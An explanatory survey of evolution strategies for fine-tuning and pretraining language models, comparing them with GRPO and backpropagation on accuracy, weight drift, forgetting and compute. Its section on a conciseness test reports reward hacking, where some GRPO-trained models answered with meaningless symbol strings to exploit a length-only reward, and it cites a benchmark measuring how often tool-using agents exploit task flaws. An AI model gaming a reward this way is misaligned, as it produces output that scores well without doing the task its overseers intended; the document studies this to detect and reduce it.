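Researchers used ES to tune the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 for web browsing, with four 80 GB GPUs and only eight copies of the model per update. The test, WebArena-Lite, has 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a forum, a shop and a code repository. Tuning raised the success rate from 29.5% to 36.2%. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, scored 34.1% without any tuning for the task. Another way to improve an agent is to distil written instructions, called skills, from its earlier attempts and add them to the prompt.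 Skills alone raised the original model's score to 33.9%, but combining them with ES gave 36.4%, only 0.2 points more than ES alone.

The web experiment has no RL baseline, because training all 27 billion weights with RL does not fit in the memory of those four GPUs. GRPO on small adapters would need less memory and be the natural comparison.

ES can also run while the model works on a problem. In one experiment, an 8-billion-weight Llama model wrote Python heuristics for tasks such as finding a short route through a set of cities, and ES adjusted the weights according to how well each heuristic did. ES improved the results in 28 of 36 comparisons, usually by a small amount. For 50 cities, the best heuristics produced routes within 13.9% of the optimal length with ES and 15.3% without it.

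### Whether ES beats a well-tuned GRPO

Researchers disagree about the single-attempt results. Qiu and colleagues conclude that ES consistently outperforms standard RL methods. Zheng and colleagues, who favour ES for agents, write that it does slightly worse than RL on single-turn reasoning. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) calls the two methods comparable on Countdown and criticises Qiu and colleagues for not adequately testing whether the gains carry over to other tasks.

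The strength of the GRPO baseline accounts for part of the disagreement. In the Sudoku experiment, Zheng and colleagues ran GRPO twice with different settings for how randomly it draws tokens during training. At 10 cells, one run reached 44.8% and the other 67.7%. This 23-point difference is larger than almost every gap between ES and GRPO in these papers. ES clearly beat the weaker run at 10 cells but lost to the better one.

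ES is also sensitive to its settings. The σ schedule added 10 points at 15 cells, and in Kaya and Hashemi's experiments a fourfold increase in σ eliminated most of the reward. But σ = 0.001 has worked across many models and tasks, while the best RL settings changed from model to model in the Countdown runs. ES is therefore the safer choice for a user who can do little tuning, even if a perfectly tuned GRPO would match it.

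Which method does better also depends on the task. ES was ahead on Countdown in the runs of both Qiu and colleagues and Gan and Isola. On GSM8K, Ba and colleagues found GRPO ahead at one attempt for all three models, whereas Gan and Isola found GRPO ahead for a 0.5-billion-weight model but behind for a 3-billion-weight one. On competition mathematics, the two methods score about the same at one attempt. The advantage of ES at many attempts is more consistent, and two groups have found it using different training code.

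Two research groups produced most of the evidence. *Beyond the Best Guess* shares six of its seven authors with the original study by Qiu and colleagues, and the Pass@K paper by Ba and colleagues shares three authors with the paper on agents. Hayes and colleagues also compared their larger models with published RL models instead of new runs, so the training recipes differ in more than the optimiser. A fair test would try the same number of hyperparameter settings for both methods, choose the final weights on separate validation questions, and repeat each training run with several seeds.

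Hayes and colleagues used ES on the MATH problems to tune the largest model in these experiments, which has 32 billion weights. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the tuned model's lead over a published RL model grew with the number of attempts. The hardest task is probably web browsing, where the tuned 27-billion-weight agent still fails nearly two thirds of the time.

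## Checking what ES fine-tuning changed besides the reward

ES changes almost every weight of a language model, but very few of those changes affect the training score. The rest can still change how the model behaves on other tasks. Researchers disagree about how much harm these changes do, partly because they have measured it after runs with very different step lengths.

### Why the weights travel so far

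Suppose a weight has no effect on the score. Its gradient is zero, so plain gradient descent leaves it alone. ES moves it anyway, by a random amount with a standard deviation of α/√N per z-scored update, as the section on population and step length explained. The next update adds fresh noise, so over T updates the weight follows a random walk with variance α²T/N. Summing over all d weights gives the expected squared distance from the start:

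E‖θ_T − θ_0‖² ≈ α²dT/N.

The formula ignores the weights that do matter, because with 30 copies and billions of weights nearly all of the movement is random.

With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30, the formula gives a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of about 87. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) measured a distance of 87.28 after an ES run with these settings, compared with 1.00 for GRPO. They then trained the same model, a Qwen3 with four billion weights, on three more tasks. The table compares the measured distances with the formula's values, calculated using the exact number of weights.

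| Tasks trained so far | ES updates | Formula | ES, measured | GRPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| and mathematics | 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| and chemistry | 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| and BoolQ | 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula has no fitted constants and does not depend on the task. An ES run with random scores would move the weights just as far, so a large drift does not show that the model has learned a lot.

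In a longer run of 500 updates on one task, the squared distance grew linearly, 3.6% below the formula for Qwen3 and 2.4% above it for a Llama model with 3.2 billion weights. The normalisation layers were the exception: their few weights moved quickly and then stopped. Hoy and colleagues suggest that the score curves sharply in those directions and holds the weights in place. Rounding may also be a cause. One normalisation layer in Qwen3 did not move at all in 500 updates, and a typical change of 0.00014 per update is too small to alter a weight near 1 in bfloat16.

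### Two routes to similar accuracy

The four tasks were Countdown, competition mathematics, chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each had 200 training prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model trained on a single task.

| Task | Original | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
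| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

ES with 300 updates was best on every task, but it used about 11 times as much computation as GRPO, and ES with 100 updates used 3.7 times as much.

When the model learned the tasks one after another, 300 ES updates per task clearly hurt its performance on the earlier ones, so Hoy and colleagues used 100. The next table gives the average accuracy over three seeds, in training order.

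| Task | ES, just after its training | ES, after all four | GRPO, just after its training | GRPO, after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 74.5 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| Mathematics | 71.7 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 74.3 |
| Chemistry | 74.9 | 73.8 | 64.5 | 66.1 |
| BoolQ | 87.5 | 87.5 | 89.8 | 89.8 |

ES lost 10 points of accuracy on Countdown, mostly during the BoolQ training, and the drop varied a lot between seeds (the final accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.8 points). In a single run with the Llama model, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO. Under ES, but not GRPO, chemistry accuracy rose from 63.8% to 69.5% before the chemistry training began.

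On two benchmarks outside the four tasks, the ES model scored lower than the original model on one and higher on the other. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the original model scored 77.5%, the ES model 73.8% and the GRPO model 78.3%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the original model scored 79.7%, the ES model 81.9% and the GRPO model 78.4%. The MMLU result is stronger evidence because the ES model's loss there amounts to about 520 of 14,042 questions, while its gain on IFEval amounts to 12 of 541 prompts.

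ES and GRPO also changed the weights differently. After the Countdown training, 88.0% of the weights had changed by less than 0.00001 under GRPO, compared with 3.8% under ES. Rounding may explain some of GRPO's near-zero changes, since its average change of about 0.000016 per weight is too small for bfloat16 to represent in a weight of ordinary size. The stable rank, which roughly counts the independent directions in which a weight matrix changed, was about 1,100 for ES and 60 for GRPO. The overall changes from the two methods were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.0001.

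Even so, no barrier separated the two solutions. Hoy and colleagues tested three models at equal intervals on the straight line between the final ES weights and the final GRPO weights. Accuracy changed smoothly along the line and often matched or beat both ends. The random walk explains this, because most of the line runs through directions that do not affect the four tasks.

ES fine-tuning can harm performance on other tasks. When Hoy and colleagues moved the weights along the ES direction, MMLU and IFEval accuracy fell about as much as it did along random directions. Accuracy fell more per unit of distance along the GRPO direction, but GRPO moves the weights only about a hundredth as far as ES does.

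### The dispute over forgetting

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, by Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, reports the most serious damage. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 200 Countdown problems with ES and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a description. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best value. A model trained with GRPO on the same problems kept its HellaSwag accuracy. After 500 updates, the ES weights had moved about 1,000 times as far as the GRPO weights, and Abdi and colleagues blame the forgetting on these large, dense changes.

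Ba and colleagues disagree, reporting that ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times farther from their starting values than GRPO did, yet the models did about as well as before on tasks they had not trained on. For the three models trained on GSM8K, average single-attempt accuracy on five other tasks changed by 0.0, +1.4 and −0.5 percentage points under ES. Accuracy fell on some individual tasks, such as HotpotQA, a question-answering task, where the smallest model dropped from 27.6% to 24.9%, but it fell as much under GRPO. A reasoning model trained on harder mathematics improved from 42.9% to 44.0% on four non-mathematical tasks.

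They argue that the earlier evidence covers one model, one training task and one held-out test, and that with only 200 problems, overfitting could explain the result. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a single held-out test.

The ratio to GRPO's distance is a poor guide to harm, because it depends on how little GRPO moved. The random walk gives a more useful number. Each weight that the score does not constrain ends up displaced by about

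s = α√(T/N),

as if someone had added Gaussian noise of scale s to the original model. By the Taylor expansion from the section on leaving poor regions, such noise lowers the score on another task by about ½s² times that task's total curvature, so the loss should grow in proportion to the number of updates.

| Run | Updates | s | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues, GSM8K | 234 | 0.0007 | −0.5 to +1.4 points on average |
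| Hoy and colleagues, one task | 100 | 0.0014 | −0.5 points on MMLU |
| Abdi and colleagues, Countdown | 500 | 0.0020 | about 10% below the best HellaSwag accuracy |
| Hoy and colleagues, four tasks | 400 | 0.0027 | −3.7 points on MMLU |

The models that drifted least kept their other abilities. Ba and colleagues used a third of the learning rate of the Hoy runs and half that of the Abdi runs. The models and tests differ too much for the table to give a safe threshold, and small models probably tolerate less noise. Within the Hoy runs, which share a model and test, the drop in MMLU score was 0.5, 1.3, 2.9 and 3.7 points after 100, 200, 300 and 400 updates, roughly in proportion to the number of updates.

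### Overfitting or drift

The runs with 100 and 300 updates per task are a fairer test of the two explanations because both used the same 200 prompts. GRPO also used those prompts, but without the KL penalty that may have protected it in the Abdi runs.

On all four tasks, accuracy on new prompts of the same kind was higher after 300 updates than after 100, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. Overfitting should have made that accuracy stagnate or fall, and the training curves showed no sign of it. Drift predicts what Hoy and colleagues saw. Three times as many updates move the weights √3 times as far, to a distance of about 300 after four tasks instead of 173, and the damage appears on the earlier tasks.

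So drift explains these runs better, but a weaker form of Ba and colleagues' objection could still be right. A model can specialise too much in one type of question, and new questions of that type would not reveal it. Ba and colleagues' own runs cannot separate the two explanations, because they used both thousands of training questions and much shorter steps. A direct test would repeat the 300-update runs with a few thousand prompts and the same α. If performance on the earlier tasks still dropped, the small training set would not be the cause.

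A control that takes less compute is to shuffle the scores among the perturbed copies of the model before each update. The weights then drift just as far but the model learns nothing from the reward, so any drop in performance on other tasks comes from the drift alone.

### Whether a few large changes do all the work

Ba and colleagues give another reason not to worry about drift. They reset every weight that had changed by less than a threshold to its original value. In a Llama model with three billion weights, resetting 78% of the changed weights lowered GSM8K accuracy only from 81.7% to 81.6%. Resetting 93% lowered it to 78.4%, close to the 77.7% the model scored before fine-tuning. They conclude that a small subset of the weights accounts for the gains.

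A random walk would give much the same result without any special subset of weights. The changes in this model fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.0008, slightly more than the 0.0007 the formula gives. If each weight's change is a large random part plus a tiny useful part, the weights that happened to move far in the useful direction account for a disproportionate share of the progress. For a bell curve, the largest 22% of the changes account for 68% of both the squared distance and the movement in the useful direction. The measured share of the squared distance was 69%.

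Most of the largest changes were in normalisation weights, and Ba and colleagues suggest that ES adapts the model partly through these layers. Rounding may be responsible here too. The maximum changes, 0.0117 and 0.0156, match three and four times the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers just below 1, where a single rounding error is large.

The calculation also suggests that shrinking every change to 68% of its size would undo drift better than resetting small changes. Shrinking keeps the same uphill movement as resetting but leaves only 46% of the squared distance, so it should do less damage to other tasks. Nobody has yet compared the two on held-out tests.

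### The conciseness test

A model can also score well by exploiting a flaw in the reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Qiu and colleagues compared ES and GRPO on a reward that invites it. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights to answer briefly, using

R = −|len(y) − len(s)|,

where y is the model's answer, s is the shortest correct answer and len counts characters. The reward ignores whether y is correct. For "Name one primary color", s is "Red", so any three characters get the full reward.

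Each method ran for 1,000 updates with four random seeds. The table gives the average reward and the KL divergence from the original model, with standard deviations over the runs. The rewards are positive, so they must be on a rescaled version of R. For GRPO, β is the weight of the KL penalty.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
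| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

With little or no KL penalty, some GRPO runs learned to answer with short strings of meaningless symbols. ES never did, even with no penalty. It also reached similar rewards with a lower KL divergence and much more consistent results. Qiu and colleagues report a 15.5-fold difference in consistency, but they divided GRPO's largest standard deviation by ES's smallest. The comparison most favourable to GRPO gives a difference of about 5 times. The averages leave out the runs that hacked the reward, so the first two rows make GRPO look better than it was.

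They offer two explanations for the difference. GRPO samples every token at random, so it has many chances to find a symbol that earns reward, and it then reinforces that symbol. ES raises the average score of all the perturbed copies, so a trick that works only for very precise weights adds little to that average. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tests neither. Averaging would also protect only against fragile tricks. If a checker accepts any answer that contains the right number somewhere, a model can list many numbers, and noise of σ = 0.001 is unlikely to stop it from doing so.

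The test is also very small, with one model, two training prompts and eight test prompts. ES ran 12 times, with four seeds at each of three noise levels. If ES hacked this reward in one run out of five, all 12 runs would still be clean about 7% of the time. The result shows that ES can optimise a flawed reward without hacking it where GRPO with a weak penalty fails, but not that ES is safe with flawed rewards in general.

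The KL result does not generalise well either. Hoy and colleagues found the same pattern on the trained task. After Countdown training, the median divergence on Countdown was 0.20 nats for ES and 0.38 for GRPO. On other tasks, ES usually had the higher divergence. After mathematics training, for example, the median divergence on chemistry questions was 0.31 nats for ES and 0.01 for GRPO. A low KL divergence on the trained task is therefore weak evidence that the model changed little on other tasks.

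*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) offers a broader test of reward hacking, measuring how often agents with tools exploit flaws in four families of tasks. DeepSeek-V3, tuned mainly on worked examples, did so in 0.4–0.8% of cases, compared with 12–16% for R1-Zero, which was trained with RL from the same base model. Their training also differed in other ways, so RL may not be the only cause. Running ES-tuned and GRPO-tuned versions of one model through tasks like these would be far more informative than the conciseness test.

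### Checks after an ES run

1. Measure the distance from the original weights and compare it with α√(dT/N). A much shorter distance suggests that rounding erased updates. A much longer one suggests a mistake, such as an extra 1/σ in the update or noise that the program did not fully subtract after scoring.
2. Add Gaussian noise of scale α√(T/N) to the original model and run the held-out tests on it. This takes no training, so it is worth doing before the run as well. If the noisy model loses about as much as the tuned one, drift is the cause, and the remedy is a smaller α, more copies or fewer updates. If only the tuned model gets worse, the training task itself is the problem, and more varied prompts may help.
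3. Test several saved checkpoints on at least two abilities that the training did not target, with thousands of questions if possible. Keep the earliest checkpoint at which the target score has levelled off. In the Abdi runs, that would have meant stopping after about 200 updates.
4. Measure the KL divergence on prompts from other tasks, not only on the trained one.
5. Read a sample of the highest-scoring answers, and score them with a measure that the reward left out. For the conciseness task, that measure would be whether the answer is correct.
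6. If the tuned model has lost other abilities, test versions that keep 90%, 80% and 70% of the change in every weight. The damage from drift falls with the square of that share, while the gain on the target task should fall more slowly.

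## Pretraining language models without backpropagation

In pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning, a language model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, often over hundreds of billions of tokens. Practically every language model in use was pretrained with backpropagation. Sarkar and colleagues tried pretraining with ES, and in the autumn of 2026 two groups published other methods that avoid a full backward pass. Both groups report better results than ES, but their methods still need far more computation than backpropagation to reach the same loss.

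### Why random weights are harder

Evolution strategies can fine-tune billions of weights with about 30 perturbed copies of the model because, near pretrained weights, the score depends on only a few directions. A randomly initialised model lacks this structure. It has to learn spelling, grammar and facts, so a large share of its weights must change in a coordinated way.

The noise in the gradient estimate then matters much more. When M weights move together and the estimate uses n antithetic pairs, its squared error is (M − 1)/n times the squared length of the true gradient (see the section on choosing a method), so n must grow in proportion to M to keep the error constant. The computation for each forward pass also grows in proportion to M, so the computation per update grows with M², as Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) point out in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*.

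Pretraining also lacks the features that favour ES on other problems. The loss is smooth, and the correct next token is always known. A batch of 64 sequences with 1,024 tokens each contains 65,536 predictions. Backpropagation uses all of them to adjust every weight, with about as much compute as three forward passes, while each perturbed copy of the model in ES yields only their average loss. The remaining reasons to try ES are hardware that cannot run a backward pass and networks without useful derivatives.

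### A million copies of an integer network

Sarkar and colleagues trained such a network, an integer-only language model, with EGGROLL, their low-rank form of ES. They kept the data batch at 16 and raised the population from 2 to 1,048,576 copies. The largest population reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer trained with backpropagation and 8 for guessing evenly among the 256 possible bytes. They conclude that methods that use only one pair of copies per update, such as MeZO, are unsuitable for pretraining.

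The Transformer was a weak baseline because it was trained with plain SGD, whereas engineers normally use Adam or a similar optimiser. ES also needs at least 20,000 times as much computation per update. Even if each copy processes only one of the 16 sequences, an ES update takes about a million sequence passes, while an SGD step on all 16 takes the equivalent of 48.

### Splitting the model into separately scored experts

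SOMA (Sharded Optimization Mixture of Assemblies), the method of Chaubard and colleagues, reduces the number of weights that share a score. It divides the model into N smaller networks, called experts, and scores each one only on its own text. The relative error of an expert's estimate is then (M/N − 1)/n, about N times smaller, because noise in the other experts never enters its score. The computation per pair stays the same in total. Training and use follow these steps:

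1. Train one seed network for 1,000 updates on 10 billion bytes of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text.
2. Sort 100 billion bytes of the collection into N clusters according to the words they contain.
3. Give each expert a copy of the seed network's body, one cluster and its own GPU.
4. For each update, score 64 antithetic pairs on 64 sequences of 1,024 bytes, and pass the gradient estimate to Adam.
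5. To predict new text, choose up to four experts whose clusters best match the beginning of the text, and average their predicted probabilities.

The experts are LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. SOMA trains the output layer with its exact gradient, which is easy to compute from the prediction error and the layer's input, so it is a zeroth-order method only for the body of the network.

The table compares models with about 8.4 million weights after similar amounts of computation on RTX 5090 GPUs. The loss is in nats per byte (one nat is about 1.44 bits) on text not used in training.

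| Method | Pairs or copies per update | Updates | GPU-hours | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOMA, two experts | 64 pairs | 65,000 per expert | 150 | 1.76 |
| One network | 64 pairs | 30,000 | 152 | 2.00 |
| One network | 256 pairs | 1,320 | 150 | 2.11 |
| One network | 1,024 pairs | 839 | 148 | 2.00 |
| EGGROLL | 1,048,576 copies | 7,400 | 141 | 2.21 |

The ranking was the same on WikiText-103, a different collection, where SOMA reached 2.07, the single networks 2.25–2.36 and EGGROLL 2.49.

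Less noisy estimates account for only part of SOMA's lead. Its smaller networks ran faster and exchanged no data, so SOMA made 2.2 times as many updates per GPU-hour. After 30,000 updates per expert, its loss was 1.87, about half the way from 2.00 to 1.76. To isolate the effect of separate scores, Chaubard and colleagues trained the same four experts from the same weights, once with separate losses and once with the sum of all four. After 1,000 updates, the test loss was 0.035 lower with separate losses. When they repeated the test after 4 million updates, the difference after 10,000 more updates was only 0.0003.

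The single networks with large populations are weak controls. They ran on 16 and 32 GPUs, and their GPU-hours include communication and waiting time. Within the budget they evaluated 0.34 and 0.86 million pairs, compared with 1.92 million for the run with 64 pairs. They also started from the same learning rate, although larger populations give more accurate gradient estimates, which allow larger steps. The run with 1,024 pairs matched the 64-pair run with less than half as many pairs in total, so a well-tuned large population on faster connections might narrow SOMA's lead. The EGGROLL run used a different recurrent architecture, so its result does not isolate the effect of the optimiser either.

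### The gap to backpropagation in GPU-hours

Chaubard and colleagues also trained models of the same size with backpropagation through time, the standard way to compute gradients in recurrent networks. The next table gives validation loss in nats per byte at equal GPU-hours. The hardware and training recipes differ. The entry for one network with backpropagation at 100 GPU-hours comes from a checkpoint at 97 GPU-hours.

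| Experts | Forward passes only, 50 GPU-hours | Backpropagation, 50 GPU-hours | Forward passes only, 100 GPU-hours | Backpropagation, 100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 1.02 | 2.03 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.07 | 1.83 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 2.09 | 1.18 | 2.02 | 1.18 |

Every split into experts makes a model trained with backpropagation worse, because the experts cannot share what they learn. When the model is trained without backpropagation, splitting it into two experts improves it overall, but splitting it into eight loses most of that gain at these budgets.

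Larger budgets did not close the gap. Eight very small experts, with 32,900 weights each and 1,024 pairs per update, reached a validation loss of 1.69 after about 1,070 GPU-hours. Backpropagation reached 1.02 in 50 GPU-hours, so it needed less than a twentieth of the computation to reach 1.69. The longest run, with 256 experts, used 41,900 GPU-hours and reached 1.71, so matching a loss of 1.02 would take that model more than 800 times as much computation as backpropagation, if it could reach that loss at all.

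The 256 experts are more useful at prediction time. Only four of them run for any text, so the model processes 2.36 million tokens per second, compared with 257,000 for a model of the same total size with eight experts.

### Noise at every token

Dahal, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Dust*, keep the Transformer whole and change what receives the noise. They work at Q Labs, a small research company. A linear layer in a Transformer turns the input x_t at token t into the output y_t = Wx_t, where W is the layer's weight matrix. Dust leaves W alone and adds noise to the output,

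y_t → y_t + σa_t,

with a fresh Gaussian vector a_t at every token. The effect on the token is the same as if the layer had used slightly different weights, W + σa_t x_tᵀ/‖x_t‖². A batch of eight sequences with 1,024 tokens therefore tests 8,192 versions of the layer in one forward pass, without making a copy of W. Dahal and colleagues call this a virtual population. In EGGROLL, each copy needs a sequence of its own.

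The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了* (2026), describes how Dust turns the noise into an update:

1. Run the model with noise, and record how much the loss at each token improves or worsens compared with a run without noise.
2. Give the noise at token t a reward that adds up the improvements at that token and at later ones, with a decay factor γ that controls how much the later tokens count. Later tokens matter because attention lets them read information from earlier ones.
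3. Repeat with new noise, and average the noise vectors weighted by their rewards. The result ĝ_t estimates the gradient of the loss with respect to y_t.
4. Multiply ĝ_t by the layer's input to get the gradient estimate for the weights, ĝ_t x_tᵀ, and combine these over the tokens.

Dust also saves work in step 4 because the forward pass gives x_t exactly, so only ĝ_t needs estimating, and it has one entry per output of the layer. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the cosine formula from the section on choosing a method gives an expected cosine of about 0.28 between ĝ_t and the true value with 64 draws. Weight noise would need about 49,000 copies to reach the same cosine on the layer's 589,824 weights. This calculation ignores interference between tokens and layers, which makes Dust's estimates worse, and averaging over tokens, which makes them better.

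To limit interference, Dust perturbs different types of layer in separate passes and stores the unperturbed intermediate results for reuse. Inside an attention block, it rewards noise according to how the block's output changes and whether that change agrees with the error signal already estimated for the output, instead of using the token losses.

### Dust compared with backpropagation and EGGROLL

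The experiments used FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and models with 2 million to 243 million weights. The longest training runs used 20 million tokens. Dust with 64 draws did better than EGGROLL with 16,384 copies, which implies an advantage of at least 256 times in the number of draws, but a draw in Dust may not take the same amount of computation as a copy in EGGROLL. Dahal and colleagues estimate that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as EGGROLL from 1 million training tokens upwards, but this range comes from extrapolation. Their version of EGGROLL trained a Transformer, whereas Sarkar and colleagues had pretrained a recurrent network.

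At most population sizes, the model with 243 million weights outperformed the one with 2 million. This is less surprising than it would be with weight noise, because activation noise works better in large networks (see the section on choosing a method).

With plain SGD and large populations, Dust matched backpropagation and beat it in several settings, though 机器之心 notes that some of these wins come from fitted curves rather than completed training runs. With AdamW, a common version of Adam, Dust did worse than backpropagation. A likely reason is that Adam rescales updates using the size of recent gradients, and much of that size is noise when the gradients are estimated by sampling.

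SOTAAZ Lab, an outside group, repeated the SGD comparison. According to 机器之心, the lab's results roughly matched the published ones but showed only a small difference between Dust and backpropagation, not the clear advantage that the Dust paper emphasises. With a better optimiser or several passes through the same data, backpropagation was clearly ahead and used much less computation.

Dahal and colleagues accept that Dust needs to use several orders of magnitude less computation before it could replace backpropagation. If a draw takes one forward pass, 64 draws take about 20 times as much computation as an SGD step, and 4,096 draws about 1,400 times as much. They expect the extra computation to become less of an obstacle over time, and cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself and overtook a version that had started from human games. They see differentiability, like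 the human games, as a shortcut that helps while computation is scarce. But AlphaGo Zero still trained its network by gradient descent, which weakens the analogy.

### Why activation noise is not ES on weights

ES on weights needs only one final score per copy. Dust also needs the input to every linear layer, the loss at every token and a way to inject noise inside the network. The product ĝ_t x_tᵀ is the one that backpropagation forms in a linear layer, except that ĝ_t is an estimate of the exact error signal. Dust is therefore a form of node perturbation, which the section on choosing a method mentioned for unusual hardware. An earlier example is *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023), which compares a clean and a noisy forward pass and removes correlations between each layer's inputs. The paper tests this method on datasets where ordinary node perturbation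 had done poorly.

Dust's results suggest that forward passes alone can give a usable gradient for a Transformer. Weight noise did far worse in the same experiments, so the results are not evidence that perturbing the weights, as ES does, can compete with SGD. The advice on σ and drift in earlier sections doesn't apply to Dust. Its updates change a weight matrix only along inputs that the layer received, so weights that had no effect on the batch don't drift at random as they do in ES.

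Dust would also lose much of its advantage if it were used to fine-tune a model on final answers, because the noise at every token would have to share a single score, as GRPO's random token choices do.

A more accurate gradient estimate makes Dust behave more like SGD. With many draws and a small σ, it would reproduce SGD's steps. If Dust beats SGD, the cause must be a remaining difference between them, such as the blurring from a larger σ or the way rewards fade over later tokens.

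### The Noise speedrun

Q Labs' *Noise* (2026) is a public contest to pretrain a language model without backpropagation. Entrants train the same GPT model, which has 37.7 million weights, in a single pass over the same 10 million tokens of FineWeb. The rules forbid automatic differentiation and hand-written backward passes. Entrants compete for the lowest validation loss and for the shortest time to reach a loss of 4.2. The baseline, Dust with AdamW, reached a loss of 4.167 after 1.76 hours. At that loss, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 65 equally likely tokens.

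Within ten days, the time to reach a loss of 4.2 fell from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds, and the best loss fell to 3.676. This is lower than the 3.769 that backpropagation reaches with Adam, but backpropagation still reaches a lower loss when it uses the same optimiser as the best entry. The best entry's advantage over backpropagation with Adam is therefore partly due to its optimiser.

Some of the speed came from spreading the work over several GPUs, so computation fell by less than the 4,000-fold cut in time. Much of the rest came from abandoning random sampling. One entry replaced the random draws with a full Hadamard cycle, a set of mutually perpendicular vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. If the pairs use every vector in the set, the errors that random directions leave in the estimate cancel exactly, leaving only the error from curvature. The entry measures the effect of every neuron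 at every token and needs no population.

Another entry measures the error signal once at the top of the network and passes it to every block. This probably works because each block of a Transformer adds its output to a running sum that reaches the top directly. The method is close to a backward pass that leaves out most of the chain rule. The fastest entries therefore resemble ES even less than Dust does.

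Q Labs writes that most of the records refine earlier ones and are tuned to this one setting, and that larger models and datasets will need more fundamental changes. The lab is raising the training set for both tracks from 10 million to 30 million tokens.
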